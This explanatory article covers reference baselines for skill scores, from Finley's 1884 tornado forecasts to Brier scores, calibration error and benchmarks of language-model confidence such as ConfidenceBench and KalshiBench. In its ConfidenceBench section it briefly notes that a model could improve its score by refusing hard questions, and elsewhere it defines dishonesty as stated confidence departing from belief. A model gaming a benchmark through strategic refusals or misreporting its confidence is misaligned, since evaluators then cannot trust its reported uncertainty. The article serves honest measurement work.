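# Choosing reference baselines when scoring model honesty and uncertainty

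## What is a skill score, and why did weather forecasters need one?

A skill score measures how much better a forecaster does than a simple alternative, such as giving the same forecast every day. Meteorologists developed the idea for weather forecasts. Researchers now use it to measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can tell what they know from what they don't. The simple alternative is called the reference, or baseline. The choice of reference matters because the same answers can look skilful against one and worthless against another.

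### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. He forecast twice a day whether conditions would favour tornadoes in the coming hours in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He published the results that July, reporting that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. Murphy (1996) pools the results into a single table in *The Finley Affair*.

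| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, but tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of cases, so their absence was easy to predict.

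Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado appeared 28% of the time when he forecast one and 0.9% of the time when he forecast none, a difference large enough to matter to a farmer in one of those districts. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't reflect this because a false alarm counts the same as a missed tornado, and Finley had more false alarms (72) than hits (28).

Gilbert's own remedy was to estimate how many hits luck alone would have produced. Someone who made 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would be right 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 times on average. Gilbert subtracted those lucky hits and attributed the rest to "skill in inference". Forecasters may have got the word "skill" from this phrase, though Murphy leaves open who used it first. In the modern usage that Murphy describes, skill means accuracy relative to a reference, and chance is only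 one possible reference.

### The Brier score

Finley's forecasts, as he scored them, amounted to yes or no. A forecaster who gives probabilities needs a different measure, and the usual one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no event, code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is then the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

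Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible, the score of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday, and it rains on Monday only. The squared differences are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. They add up to 0.41, most of it from Tuesday, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137.

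*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score and added up the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain". The original version therefore runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice today's figure for events with two outcomes. Comparing old scores with new ones requires halving the old ones first.

What worried Brier was gaming. Forecasters who know the scoring system may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and they end up forecasting something other than what they expect. The squared error removes that temptation. Say a forecaster believes the chance of rain is b but announces c. The score the forecaster should expect is

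b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c² = b(1 − b) + (c − b)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces. The second is zero when c equals b and positive otherwise, so announcing the honest belief gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. (A skill score built on the Brier score need not keep the property.)

### From score to skill score

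A Brier score of 0.137 means very little on its own, because how hard rain is to forecast depends on how often it falls. Rain that falls on half of all days is hard to forecast, but if it falls on only one day in fifty, a forecaster can get an excellent score by saying "2%" every morning.

The algebra above also shows how good that lazy strategy is. Let p be the base rate, the fraction of occasions in the set on which the event happened. A forecaster who states the same probability c every time scores p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The best constant is therefore the base rate itself, and it scores

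p(1 − p)

In the three-day example p is one third and the reference score is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222.

The skill score puts the forecaster's score and the reference's score together. In its general form, which *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, sets out, it is the share of the gap between the reference and perfection that the forecaster closes:

skill score = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

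A perfect Brier score is zero, so for the Brier score this shortens to

skill score = 1 − score / reference score

The three-day forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.137/0.222 = 0.385, which means they closed a bit over a third of the gap between the reference and a perfect score. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the reference, and anything below 0 means the forecaster would have done better to use the reference. Three days are far too few to judge a forecaster, because skill scores are unstable in small samples. The rarer the event, the more forecasts are needed for a stable score.

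The next table (author's calculation) takes one fixed Brier score, 0.09, and places it against different base rates.

| Base rate p | Reference score p(1 − p) | Skill of a forecaster who scores 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | −0.89 |

The same 0.09 is an impressive result in the first row and an embarrassing one in the last.

Brier's paper lists ten actual rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On today's scale, the forecasts score 0.095, while saying "30%" every time scores 0.21. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55 (author's calculation, after halving Brier's figures). Brier noted that no forecaster would know in advance that it would rain on exactly three occasions. A forecaster relying on past records might have said "20%" every time and scored 0.22. Against that weaker reference, the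 skill score rises slightly to 0.57.

The score for Finley's tornado forecasts depends on the reference they are compared with. The calculations for the first and last results below are the author's own. Scored by percentage correct against a reference that always says "no tornado", Finley gets a dismal (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86. In 1888, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle compared the same percentage correct with what a forecaster issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random could expect, which gives Finley 0.355. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same result as a 36% improvement on chance. Doolittle did not think the number had any scientific value.

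Suppose Finley had been allowed to forecast probabilities, and had said "28%" wherever he said "tornado" and "0.85%" wherever he said "no tornado". His Brier score would have been (100 × 0.28 × 0.72 + 2,703 × 0.0085 × 0.9915) / 2,803 = 0.0153. The base rate is 51/2,803, or 1.82%, so the reference score is 0.0179 and Finley's skill is 0.14. This somewhat overstates his skill, since he could not have known those two frequencies beforehand, but it still seems the fairest of the three numbers. Finley had a modest ability to tell dangerous days from safe ones, and his problem was that he had to forecast the dangerous ones as a definite "tornado".

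### Climatology and persistence

Weather forecasters have two standard references. Climatology is the long-run frequency or average for the place and season. If it has rained on 30% of past June days, the forecast for every June day is a 30% chance of rain. Persistence is the forecast that the latest observation will repeat, so if it is 18 degrees today, the forecast for tomorrow is 18 degrees. Neither requires any knowledge of meteorology.

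Climatology comes in two versions, which people often confuse. A forecaster can take the frequency from past records, or an evaluator can calculate it afterwards from the period being tested. The second version is the p in p(1 − p), and it uses hindsight that the forecaster doesn't have. H. H. Clayton objected to it as early as 1889, and Murphy agrees that it understates skill, because forecasters get no credit for foreseeing that the period would be unusual. Evaluations of language models mostly use this version, which is convenient but makes the reference a little harder to beat than it should be.

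Whether climatology or persistence is the stronger reference depends on the correlation r between one observation and the next. This derivation is the author's and assumes a quantity with a constant mean and a constant variance σ². Always forecasting the long-run mean (climatology) gives a mean squared error of σ², while repeating the last observation (persistence) gives 2(1 − r)σ². Persistence is therefore the better reference when r is above 0.5, and climatology is better when r is below 0.5. A forecast that puts weight r on the last observation and 1 − r on the long-run mean has an error of (1 − r²)σ², which is smaller than both whenever r is strictly between 0 and 1.

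The consequences for a skill score can be large. Take a forecasting system with a mean squared error of 0.3σ²:

| Correlation r | Skill against climatology | Skill against persistence | Skill against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

In the bottom row, the same forecasts get a skill score of 0.70 if the evaluator chooses climatology as the baseline, but 0.17 with the mixture.

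According to Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the standard should be whichever naive method is the most accurate. Researchers had published the conditions under which climatology beats persistence, and vice versa, more than 30 years earlier. They had also known for about as long that a linear combination of the two beats either one alone. Murphy was surprised that these findings had had "relatively little if any impact" on practice, and warned that the skill scores of many routine weather forecasts would fall if forecasters adopted the combination as the standard.

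In *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting*, Landsea and Knaff (2000) compared twelve models' forecasts of the 1997–98 El Niño, a strong warming of the tropical Pacific, with those of a small regression model that combines climatology, persistence and the recent trend. This was a tougher reference than persistence alone, which an earlier assessment had used to find that most forecasting models did quite well. Most of the regression model's equations use two predictors or fewer, whereas some of the twelve models were full simulations of ocean and atmosphere.

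Over the whole event, nearly all twelve models had smaller errors than persistence, but none had a smaller error than the regression model at any lead time from zero to eight months. Several did beat the regression on part of the event. One simulation forecast the onset six to eight months ahead with an error 31% smaller, but no model managed both the onset and the decay at that range. This is a single El Niño, and Landsea and Knaff had built the reference themselves, so the result may not generalize to other climate simulations. However, they had fixed the regression using data up to 1994, so it included no data from the event. They also distinguished skill from usefulness. A forecast can be accurate enough to act on and still show no skill if a much simpler method would have been just as accurate.

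Smith, Suckling and colleagues (2015) explain in *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation* why forecasters need a naive reference as well as comparisons between models. If several forecasting systems score about the same, comparing them with each other can't show whether they all do well or all do very badly. They borrow the word "equidismality" for the second case. Comparing the systems with a simple outside reference distinguishes the two cases. Leaderboards that rank language models only against one another have the same limitation.

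### From weather to language models

To apply this to a language model, an evaluator first has to define the event, which is usually that the model's answer is correct. The model answers a question and states its confidence, the probability it gives that the answer is right. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the base rate is the model's accuracy. A model that gets half its answers right has a reference score of 0.25, and one that gets 90% right has one of 0.09, so two models taking the same test can have different reference scores. In other tests the event is something in the world, such as a bill passing, so the base rate depends only on the questions and is the same for every model.

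Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, use the weather formula unchanged to score predictions of whether a line of code written by a model needs editing before the program works. They trained small classifiers on a language model's internal states to make these predictions, and reached a Brier skill score of about 0.2. For comparison, they note that other fields of forecasting treat a skill score of 0.05 as worth having, and cite the German weather service.

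The commonest thing to check in a model's confidence is its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, then of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

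ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

A well-known flaw in this measure is that a model that always states the base rate gets an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall in one group, where confidence matches accuracy. Gros and Devanbu call this "bucket collapse". Such a model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

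What it lacks is resolution, the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. The Brier score takes in both properties. When all the answers in a group share the same confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration gap − resolution + p(1 − p)

Here the calibration gap is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, and resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Dividing by p(1 − p) shows that skill against the base rate is (resolution − calibration gap) / p(1 − p). A model therefore has positive skill only if its resolution, which measures how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, is larger than its calibration gap.

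As an illustration, three invented models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right (author's calculation). Model A gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. Model B gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C gets the same questions right as B but gives 100% where B gives 90%, and 50% where B gives 30%.

| Model | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
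|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.150 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.175 | 0.271 |

C is overconfident but informative, while A provides no information beyond its overall accuracy. Yet ECE alone ranks C last and ties A with B for first place.

A model can also show uncertainty by abstaining, which means giving a reply such as "I don't know" instead of an answer. An abstention carries less information than a confidence, since it shows only that the model's confidence was below some threshold, but it is how people usually see a model's uncertainty.

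A model can state low confidence in its answers and still choose not to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, announced a penalty for wrong answers and let models choose whether to answer. A right answer earned one point and an abstention earned none. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. On a set of very hard expert questions, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% under penalties of 10 and above, but mostly answered anyway. It lost 0.688 points per question on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. It would have lost 0.004 if the researchers had used its stated confidences to decide when it should answer. The ten models compared date from 2025 and have since been overtaken, so the numbers may not describe current systems, but they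 show that a score for stated confidence and a score for abstention can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Wrong, overconfident and dishonest

When a model presents a false statement as fact, people often call it a hallucination. Benchmarks commonly report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by some total, but they differ on which total to use. People also tend to use the word for three different failings that need different tests.

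An answer is wrong when it doesn't match the truth. One wrong answer isn't a fault in itself, since a model that gives 100 answers with 70% confidence should get about 30 of them wrong. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, which takes many answers to establish. If 50 of those 100 answers turn out wrong, the model was overconfident by 20 percentage points, though it may have been sincere. A model is dishonest when what it states differs from what it considers likely, even if its answer happens to be correct. For example, it might say it is 95% confident when the rest of its behaviour points to 50%.

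*Forecast verification* draws on a 1993 essay by Allan Murphy to distinguish "consistency", the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement, from "quality", the match between the forecast and what happened. The Brier score, ECE and every skill score built on them compare statements with outcomes, so they measure quality. An evaluator can't tell from a bad score whether a model misjudged its own knowledge or misreported it. To find out, the evaluator needs independent evidence of what the model considers likely, which is hard to get. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in their own experiment, the confidence a model states may not be the probability that drives its decision to answer.

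### Four candidate references

Evaluators of language models can choose from four references, though none is an exact counterpart to persistence. The first is uniform guessing, which spreads confidence evenly over the options. On four-option questions it always states 25%, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026) calculates its expected Brier score as 0.1875. The second is the base rate, which always states the event's overall frequency, p, and scores p(1 − p). *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a benchmark of prediction-market questions, calls this reference "climatology", the term weather forecasters use. The third is a model that never answers, which makes no errors but gives no help, and scores zero wherever abstentions count as zero. The fourth is human experts answering the same questions under the same rules, and theirs is the only score that has to be measured by experiment.

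## What does a model show by beating uniform guessing?

Under the Brier score, uniform guessing can be harder to beat than a model's own base rate, even though it sounds like the easiest of the four references. Beating it shows that a model's score is better than blind guessing would normally produce, but not that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For very accurate models, the comparison gives almost no evidence of that ability either way.

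### The guesser's score

On a question with k options, a uniform guesser picks one at random and states a confidence of 1/k. With probability 1/k the pick is right, and the squared error is (1 − 1/k)². Otherwise the squared error is (1/k)². The expected Brier score is therefore

(1/k)(1 − 1/k)² + (1 − 1/k)(1/k)² = (1/k)(1 − 1/k)

A uniform guesser scores 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.09 with ten. Its score improves as the number of options grows, even though it gets fewer answers right.

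This means that a model whose answers are mostly wrong can score better than one whose answers are mostly right. A model that is right 80% of the time and always says 80% scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A ten-option guesser, which is right 10% of the time, scores 0.09, which is better. The guesser does well because it gives each answer only a 10% chance of being right, and the answer is usually wrong.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) warns medical researchers about the same effect. In one of its simulations, predictions that were 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064, while exactly correct probabilities for a less predictable outcome had a median of 0.168. Comparing scores across tests with different numbers of options can mislead in the same way. A score of 0.12 on a ten-option test is worse than guessing, with a skill score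 of −0.33, while a nominally worse score of 0.15 on a four-option test is better than guessing, with a skill score of 0.20.

The oddity disappears if the evaluator uses Brier's original version, which sums the squared errors over all the options instead of scoring only the chosen one. A uniform guesser then scores 1 − 1/k, which gets worse as the number of options, k, increases.

| Options | Guesser's score, chosen answer only | Guesser's score, summed over options |
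|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Suppose the 80% model spreads its other 20% evenly over the nine remaining options, and its mistakes are spread evenly across them too. It then scores 1 − 0.8² − 9 × (0.2/9)² = 0.356 in the summed version, far better than the guesser's 0.90 (author's calculation).

Overconfident models can score worse than the guesser in either version. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open-weight models on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions, using the summed version. Both models scored worse than the guesser in both languages. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 56% of the English questions correctly, more than twice the chance rate, but its average confidence was 95%, so it scored 0.806, worse than the guesser's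 0.75.

Qwen's confidence was still informative. On the fifth of English questions where the model most clearly favoured one answer, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%. Much of the problem was the scale of the probabilities. Adjusting all of a model's probabilities with a single fitted number, called temperature scaling, removed between 82% and 93% of the expected calibration error.

### Several kinds of random

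A model can beat uniform guessing without reading the questions if one option is correct more often than the others. In Mariya's English questions the correct answer was A 33.7% of the time, so always answering A would score 33.7%. The second model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, scored 36.9%, which is 11.9 points above the 25% expected from uniform guessing but only 3.2 points above always answering A.

The Brier score can rank this better strategy above or below uniform guessing, depending on how the evaluator computes it (author's calculations). If the evaluator scores only the chosen answer, always answering A with 33.7% confidence scores 0.337 × 0.663 = 0.223, worse than the uniform guesser's 0.1875. If the evaluator sums over the options, using each letter's actual frequency as its probability scores 0.737, slightly better than the uniform guesser's 0.75.

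Researchers also use "random baseline" for different strategies. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) draws confidence uniformly at random between 0 and 1. When the outcome is either right or wrong, this gives an expected squared error of 1/3, whatever the model's accuracy. A Brier score of 0.30 is therefore better than random confidence, but worse than always saying 50% (0.25) or guessing among four options (0.1875).

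When models predict ranges, the evaluator has even more freedom in choosing the guesser. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage, meaning how often a predicted range contained the true value, for eight models predicting the performance of algorithms. Random ranges had 36.5% coverage, higher than seven of the eight models, and the median model had 13.9%. But a guesser's coverage depends on how wide its ranges are, and one that always gave the widest possible range would cover everything. Readers can't conclude much from the comparison until they know how the evaluator generated the random ranges.

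### ConfidenceBench

*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, uses the four-option guesser as its main reference. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which its developers keep private so that they don't leak into training data. There are four kinds of question: spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, looking up a particular word in a text, and questions whose answers nobody could be expected to know. An early web page, *Confidence Bench*, gives an example of the last kind, about the colour featured in a painting in the entrance hall of a particular flat in Madrid.

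Fifteen models took the test three times each. They had to give a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and the prompt defined 25 as a random guess. The evaluators scored refusals, meaning replies without a usable letter, at 25% confidence. One human volunteer took the test once, with internet access and a minute per question.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score at 0.103, just ahead of the human's 0.105. Five models scored worse than the uniform guesser's 0.1875. The last two columns below are the author's calculations. The first is 1 − Brier/0.1875, and the second replaces 0.1875 with p(1 − p), where p is the participant's own accuracy. For the human, the second is 1 − 0.105/(0.705 × 0.295) = 0.50.

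| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill against the guesser | Skill against own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
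| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | −0.34 | −0.03 |
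| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −0.96 | −0.48 |

Changing the reference breaks the tie at the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro drops to eighth of the sixteen participants because it got the most answers right, which makes its own accuracy a tougher reference. The human moves into first place. Claude Opus 4.1 scores just below the guesser but beats its own base rate by 13%, so its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A reference that differs from model to model has its own problems, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse than both references. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it did worse than the guesser on every kind of question.

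Refusals make the figures approximate for some models. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of questions. Most refusals came on the word-lookup questions, where models mainly declined to reproduce copyrighted text. A refusal that counts as a wrong answer at 25% confidence adds a penalty of only 0.0625, a third of the guesser's expected score, so a model could improve its average by refusing questions it found hard. The Claude models and the two Gemini 3.1 models gave usable answers every time, so their rows are the safest to compare.

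Models usually gave 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, as they should for a blind guess, but the better models were right far more often than one time in four. Perhaps the wording or the choice of options gave something away. If these questions really were unguessable, even an ideal forecaster could not expect a perfect score of zero. If they made up a quarter of the test, for example, its expected score would be 0.25 × 0.1875 = 0.047.

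The human's near-tie with the best models is recent. The early web page describes a version with 100 questions and a different scoring rule, with possible scores from −10,000 to 1,000. A human tester scored 397 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. A wrong answer at full confidence lost ten times as many points as a right one earned, so a model that always claimed full confidence needed to be right 91% of the time to break even. In the 2026 version, the gap of 0.002 between the human and the two leaders is smaller than either leader's variation between runs (0.006 and 0.012), and the human score comes from only one volunteer.

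### Chance on a short test

The guesser's Brier score of 0.1875 is an average over many hypothetical tests. On a single test of 200 four-option questions, a guesser should get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.1, so 38 to 62 right answers would not be unusual. Each right answer has a squared error of 0.75² = 0.5625 and each wrong one 0.25² = 0.0625. The guesser's Brier score is therefore 0.0625 + 0.5 × accuracy, which would usually fall between 0.16 and 0.22 (author's calculation).

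Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.183) scores slightly below the guesser's 0.1875 and Claude Opus 4.1 (0.191) slightly above it, but 200 questions are too few to conclude that one beats guessing and the other doesn't. Running the test three times doesn't solve this, because repeat runs measure how much a model varies on the same questions, while the uncertainty here comes mostly from which questions the developers happened to write. The leaders' score of 0.103 is more than five of the guesser's standard deviations below 0.1875, which is enough to conclude that they beat guessing.

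Some researchers now treat chance accuracy as a range. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) ask models that control robots to place a cube on one of two pictures. They count a result as different from chance only if it falls outside a band around 50%, which runs from about 42% to 58% with 140 attempts. They take a score below the band as a sign that the model may have misunderstood the instruction, missed both pictures, or consistently preferred the wrong one.

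Neuroscientists, who often work with small data sets, ran into this problem earlier. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* describes classifiers that reached 70% accuracy on two-way problems even though the labels contained no information. The binomial distribution gives the accuracy needed for statistical significance. For 200 two-option trials, this is 56% at the 5% level and 61% at the 0.1% level, according to *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*.

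The model's score needs an error bar too, and the standard formula makes it too narrow on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests where the model's true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, instead runs from 84% to 100% (author's calculation).

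### The best of many guessers

Luck matters more when researchers try many prompts and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argued that the best of t prompts should face the best of t random guessers. Let F(j) be the probability that one guesser gets at most j of n questions right. All t guessers get at most j right with probability F(j)^t, so the expected accuracy of the best one is

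(1/n) × Σ j × [F(j)^t − F(j − 1)^t]

where the sum runs over every possible number of right answers. With 100 two-option questions and ten guessers, it comes to 57.5% instead of 50%. A longer test shrinks the effect dramatically. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same figure.

Yauney and Mimno then tried 200 choices of worked examples in the prompt for each combination of six small models, 16 tasks and three prompt lengths. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of the 288 combinations, but 56 of those 255, or 22%, fell below the stronger reference. They deliberately chose a hard setting with weak, compressed models. When they rechecked published results from two other groups, only 3% to 10% of the results that beat ordinary chance fell below the stronger reference.

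Yauney and Mimno also used each reference to predict whether the winning prompt would beat chance on fresh questions. The ordinary reference was right slightly more often than the stronger one (82% against 79%), but it produced many more false positives. The stronger reference may also be too strict in practice, because its guessers are independent, while different prompts to one model tend to produce similar answers and so have fewer separate chances to score well by luck.

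Under the Brier score, a guesser that always gives 25% confidence scores better the more answers it gets wrong, so the best-scoring guesser is the least accurate one. Among fifteen such guessers on a 200-question test, the best score would average about 0.161, which corresponds to around 39 right answers (author's calculation, using a normal approximation).

The same selection effect inflates the top score on any leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the highest of several noisy scores with the same expected value is, on average, higher than that value. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of the effect. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, rank the models on it, and measure how far each winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale this excess down to match the full number of tasks.

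On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, this correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is slightly more than the median improvement in the top score during 2025, which was 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions private, as ConfidenceBench does, prevents developers from training on them but doesn't remove this bias, which comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

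### What a win or a loss establishes

Even when a model beats uniform guessing by more than luck can explain, what that shows depends on the model's accuracy. A model with accuracy p that gives every answer confidence p scores p(1 − p), which is better than the four-option guesser's 0.1875 only if p is above 75% or below 25%. A model with accuracy between those limits that beats the guesser must therefore also beat its own base rate, so its confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 69% accuracy and a score of 0.145, is an example.

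When a model's accuracy is above 75%, beating uniform guessing doesn't show that its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475. Its skill relative to uniform guessing is 0.75, even though it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

A model can beat uniform guessing without ever expressing doubt. If it always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its error rate, so it beats the four-option guesser's 0.1875 once its accuracy passes 81.25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 82.7% accuracy, would have scored 0.173 on ConfidenceBench if it had reported 100% confidence on every question. Its actual score of 0.103 is much better, but both scores beat 0.1875, so that baseline doesn't separate them. As models get more accurate, beating the guesser becomes weaker evidence that their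 confidence reflects how likely they are to be right.

Scoring worse than uniform guessing doesn't prove that a model's confidence is useless either. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average confidence on the 87 that remained after an audit was 62%, but it resolved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

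The design made that reference very hard to beat. Because no confidence was below 50%, each of the 78 failures added at least 0.25 to the total score, so even a model that was nearly certain of all nine successes could not have scored better than about 78 × 0.25/87 = 0.224 (author's calculation). The ranking was still informative, since the model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are few, and some of the problems were related, so the size of that difference is uncertain. But a mathematician with time for only a few of these problems would probably do better to start with those in which the model had the most confidence than to pick at random.

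## What does a model show by beating a base rate?

Beating a base rate shows that a model's probabilities contain more information than a single overall frequency. The meaning of that result depends on which frequency the evaluator uses, because a language model has two, and people often confuse them. Losing to a base rate doesn't show that the model's probabilities are uninformative, since a model can give higher probabilities to likelier events and still lose because those probabilities are too extreme.

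### Two base rates

The first base rate is how often the event happens, which is the same for every model tested. If 40% of a set of forecasting questions resolve "yes", the reference score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The second base rate is how often the model is right, so the reference score differs between models.

On yes-or-no questions, an evaluator can score the same replies against either reference without changing the model's Brier score. A model that answers "no" with 80% confidence is also forecasting a 20% chance of "yes". Either way, the squared error is 0.04 if the outcome is "no" and 0.64 if it is "yes".

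The event's base rate ignores both the model's answers and its confidence. Beating it shows that the two together are more informative than knowing how often "yes" comes up. A second reference keeps the model's answers but replaces every confidence with the model's overall accuracy. Beating this one shows that the confidences help to tell which answers to trust. A model that answers well but can't tell which of its answers are wrong will beat the first reference but not the second.

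### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* introduced KalshiBench in December 2025. Its questions come from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, and each question has written rules for deciding the outcome. From the full collection of 1,531 questions, the test used a random sample of 300 that resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, so that no model could have memorized the outcomes. Sports made up 28% of the sample and politics 18%, and about 40% of the questions resolved "yes".

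Five models gave a yes-or-no answer to each question and a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer was "yes".

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 | −0.407 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | −0.437 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 | −0.446 |
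| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 | −0.799 |

Only Opus 4.5 had positive skill. The paper concludes that the other four models' probabilities were "worse than uninformed guessing". It also concludes that extended reasoning, which GPT-5.2-XHigh used heavily, worsens calibration.

Opus's result is modest. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and Opus's skill against that baseline is 1 − 0.227/0.25 = 0.09 (author's calculation). Against the rounded base-rate score of 0.24, its skill is 0.05. The published skill of 0.057 uses a more precise base-rate score of 0.2407, calculated from the 121 "yes" outcomes in 300 listed in the results tables.

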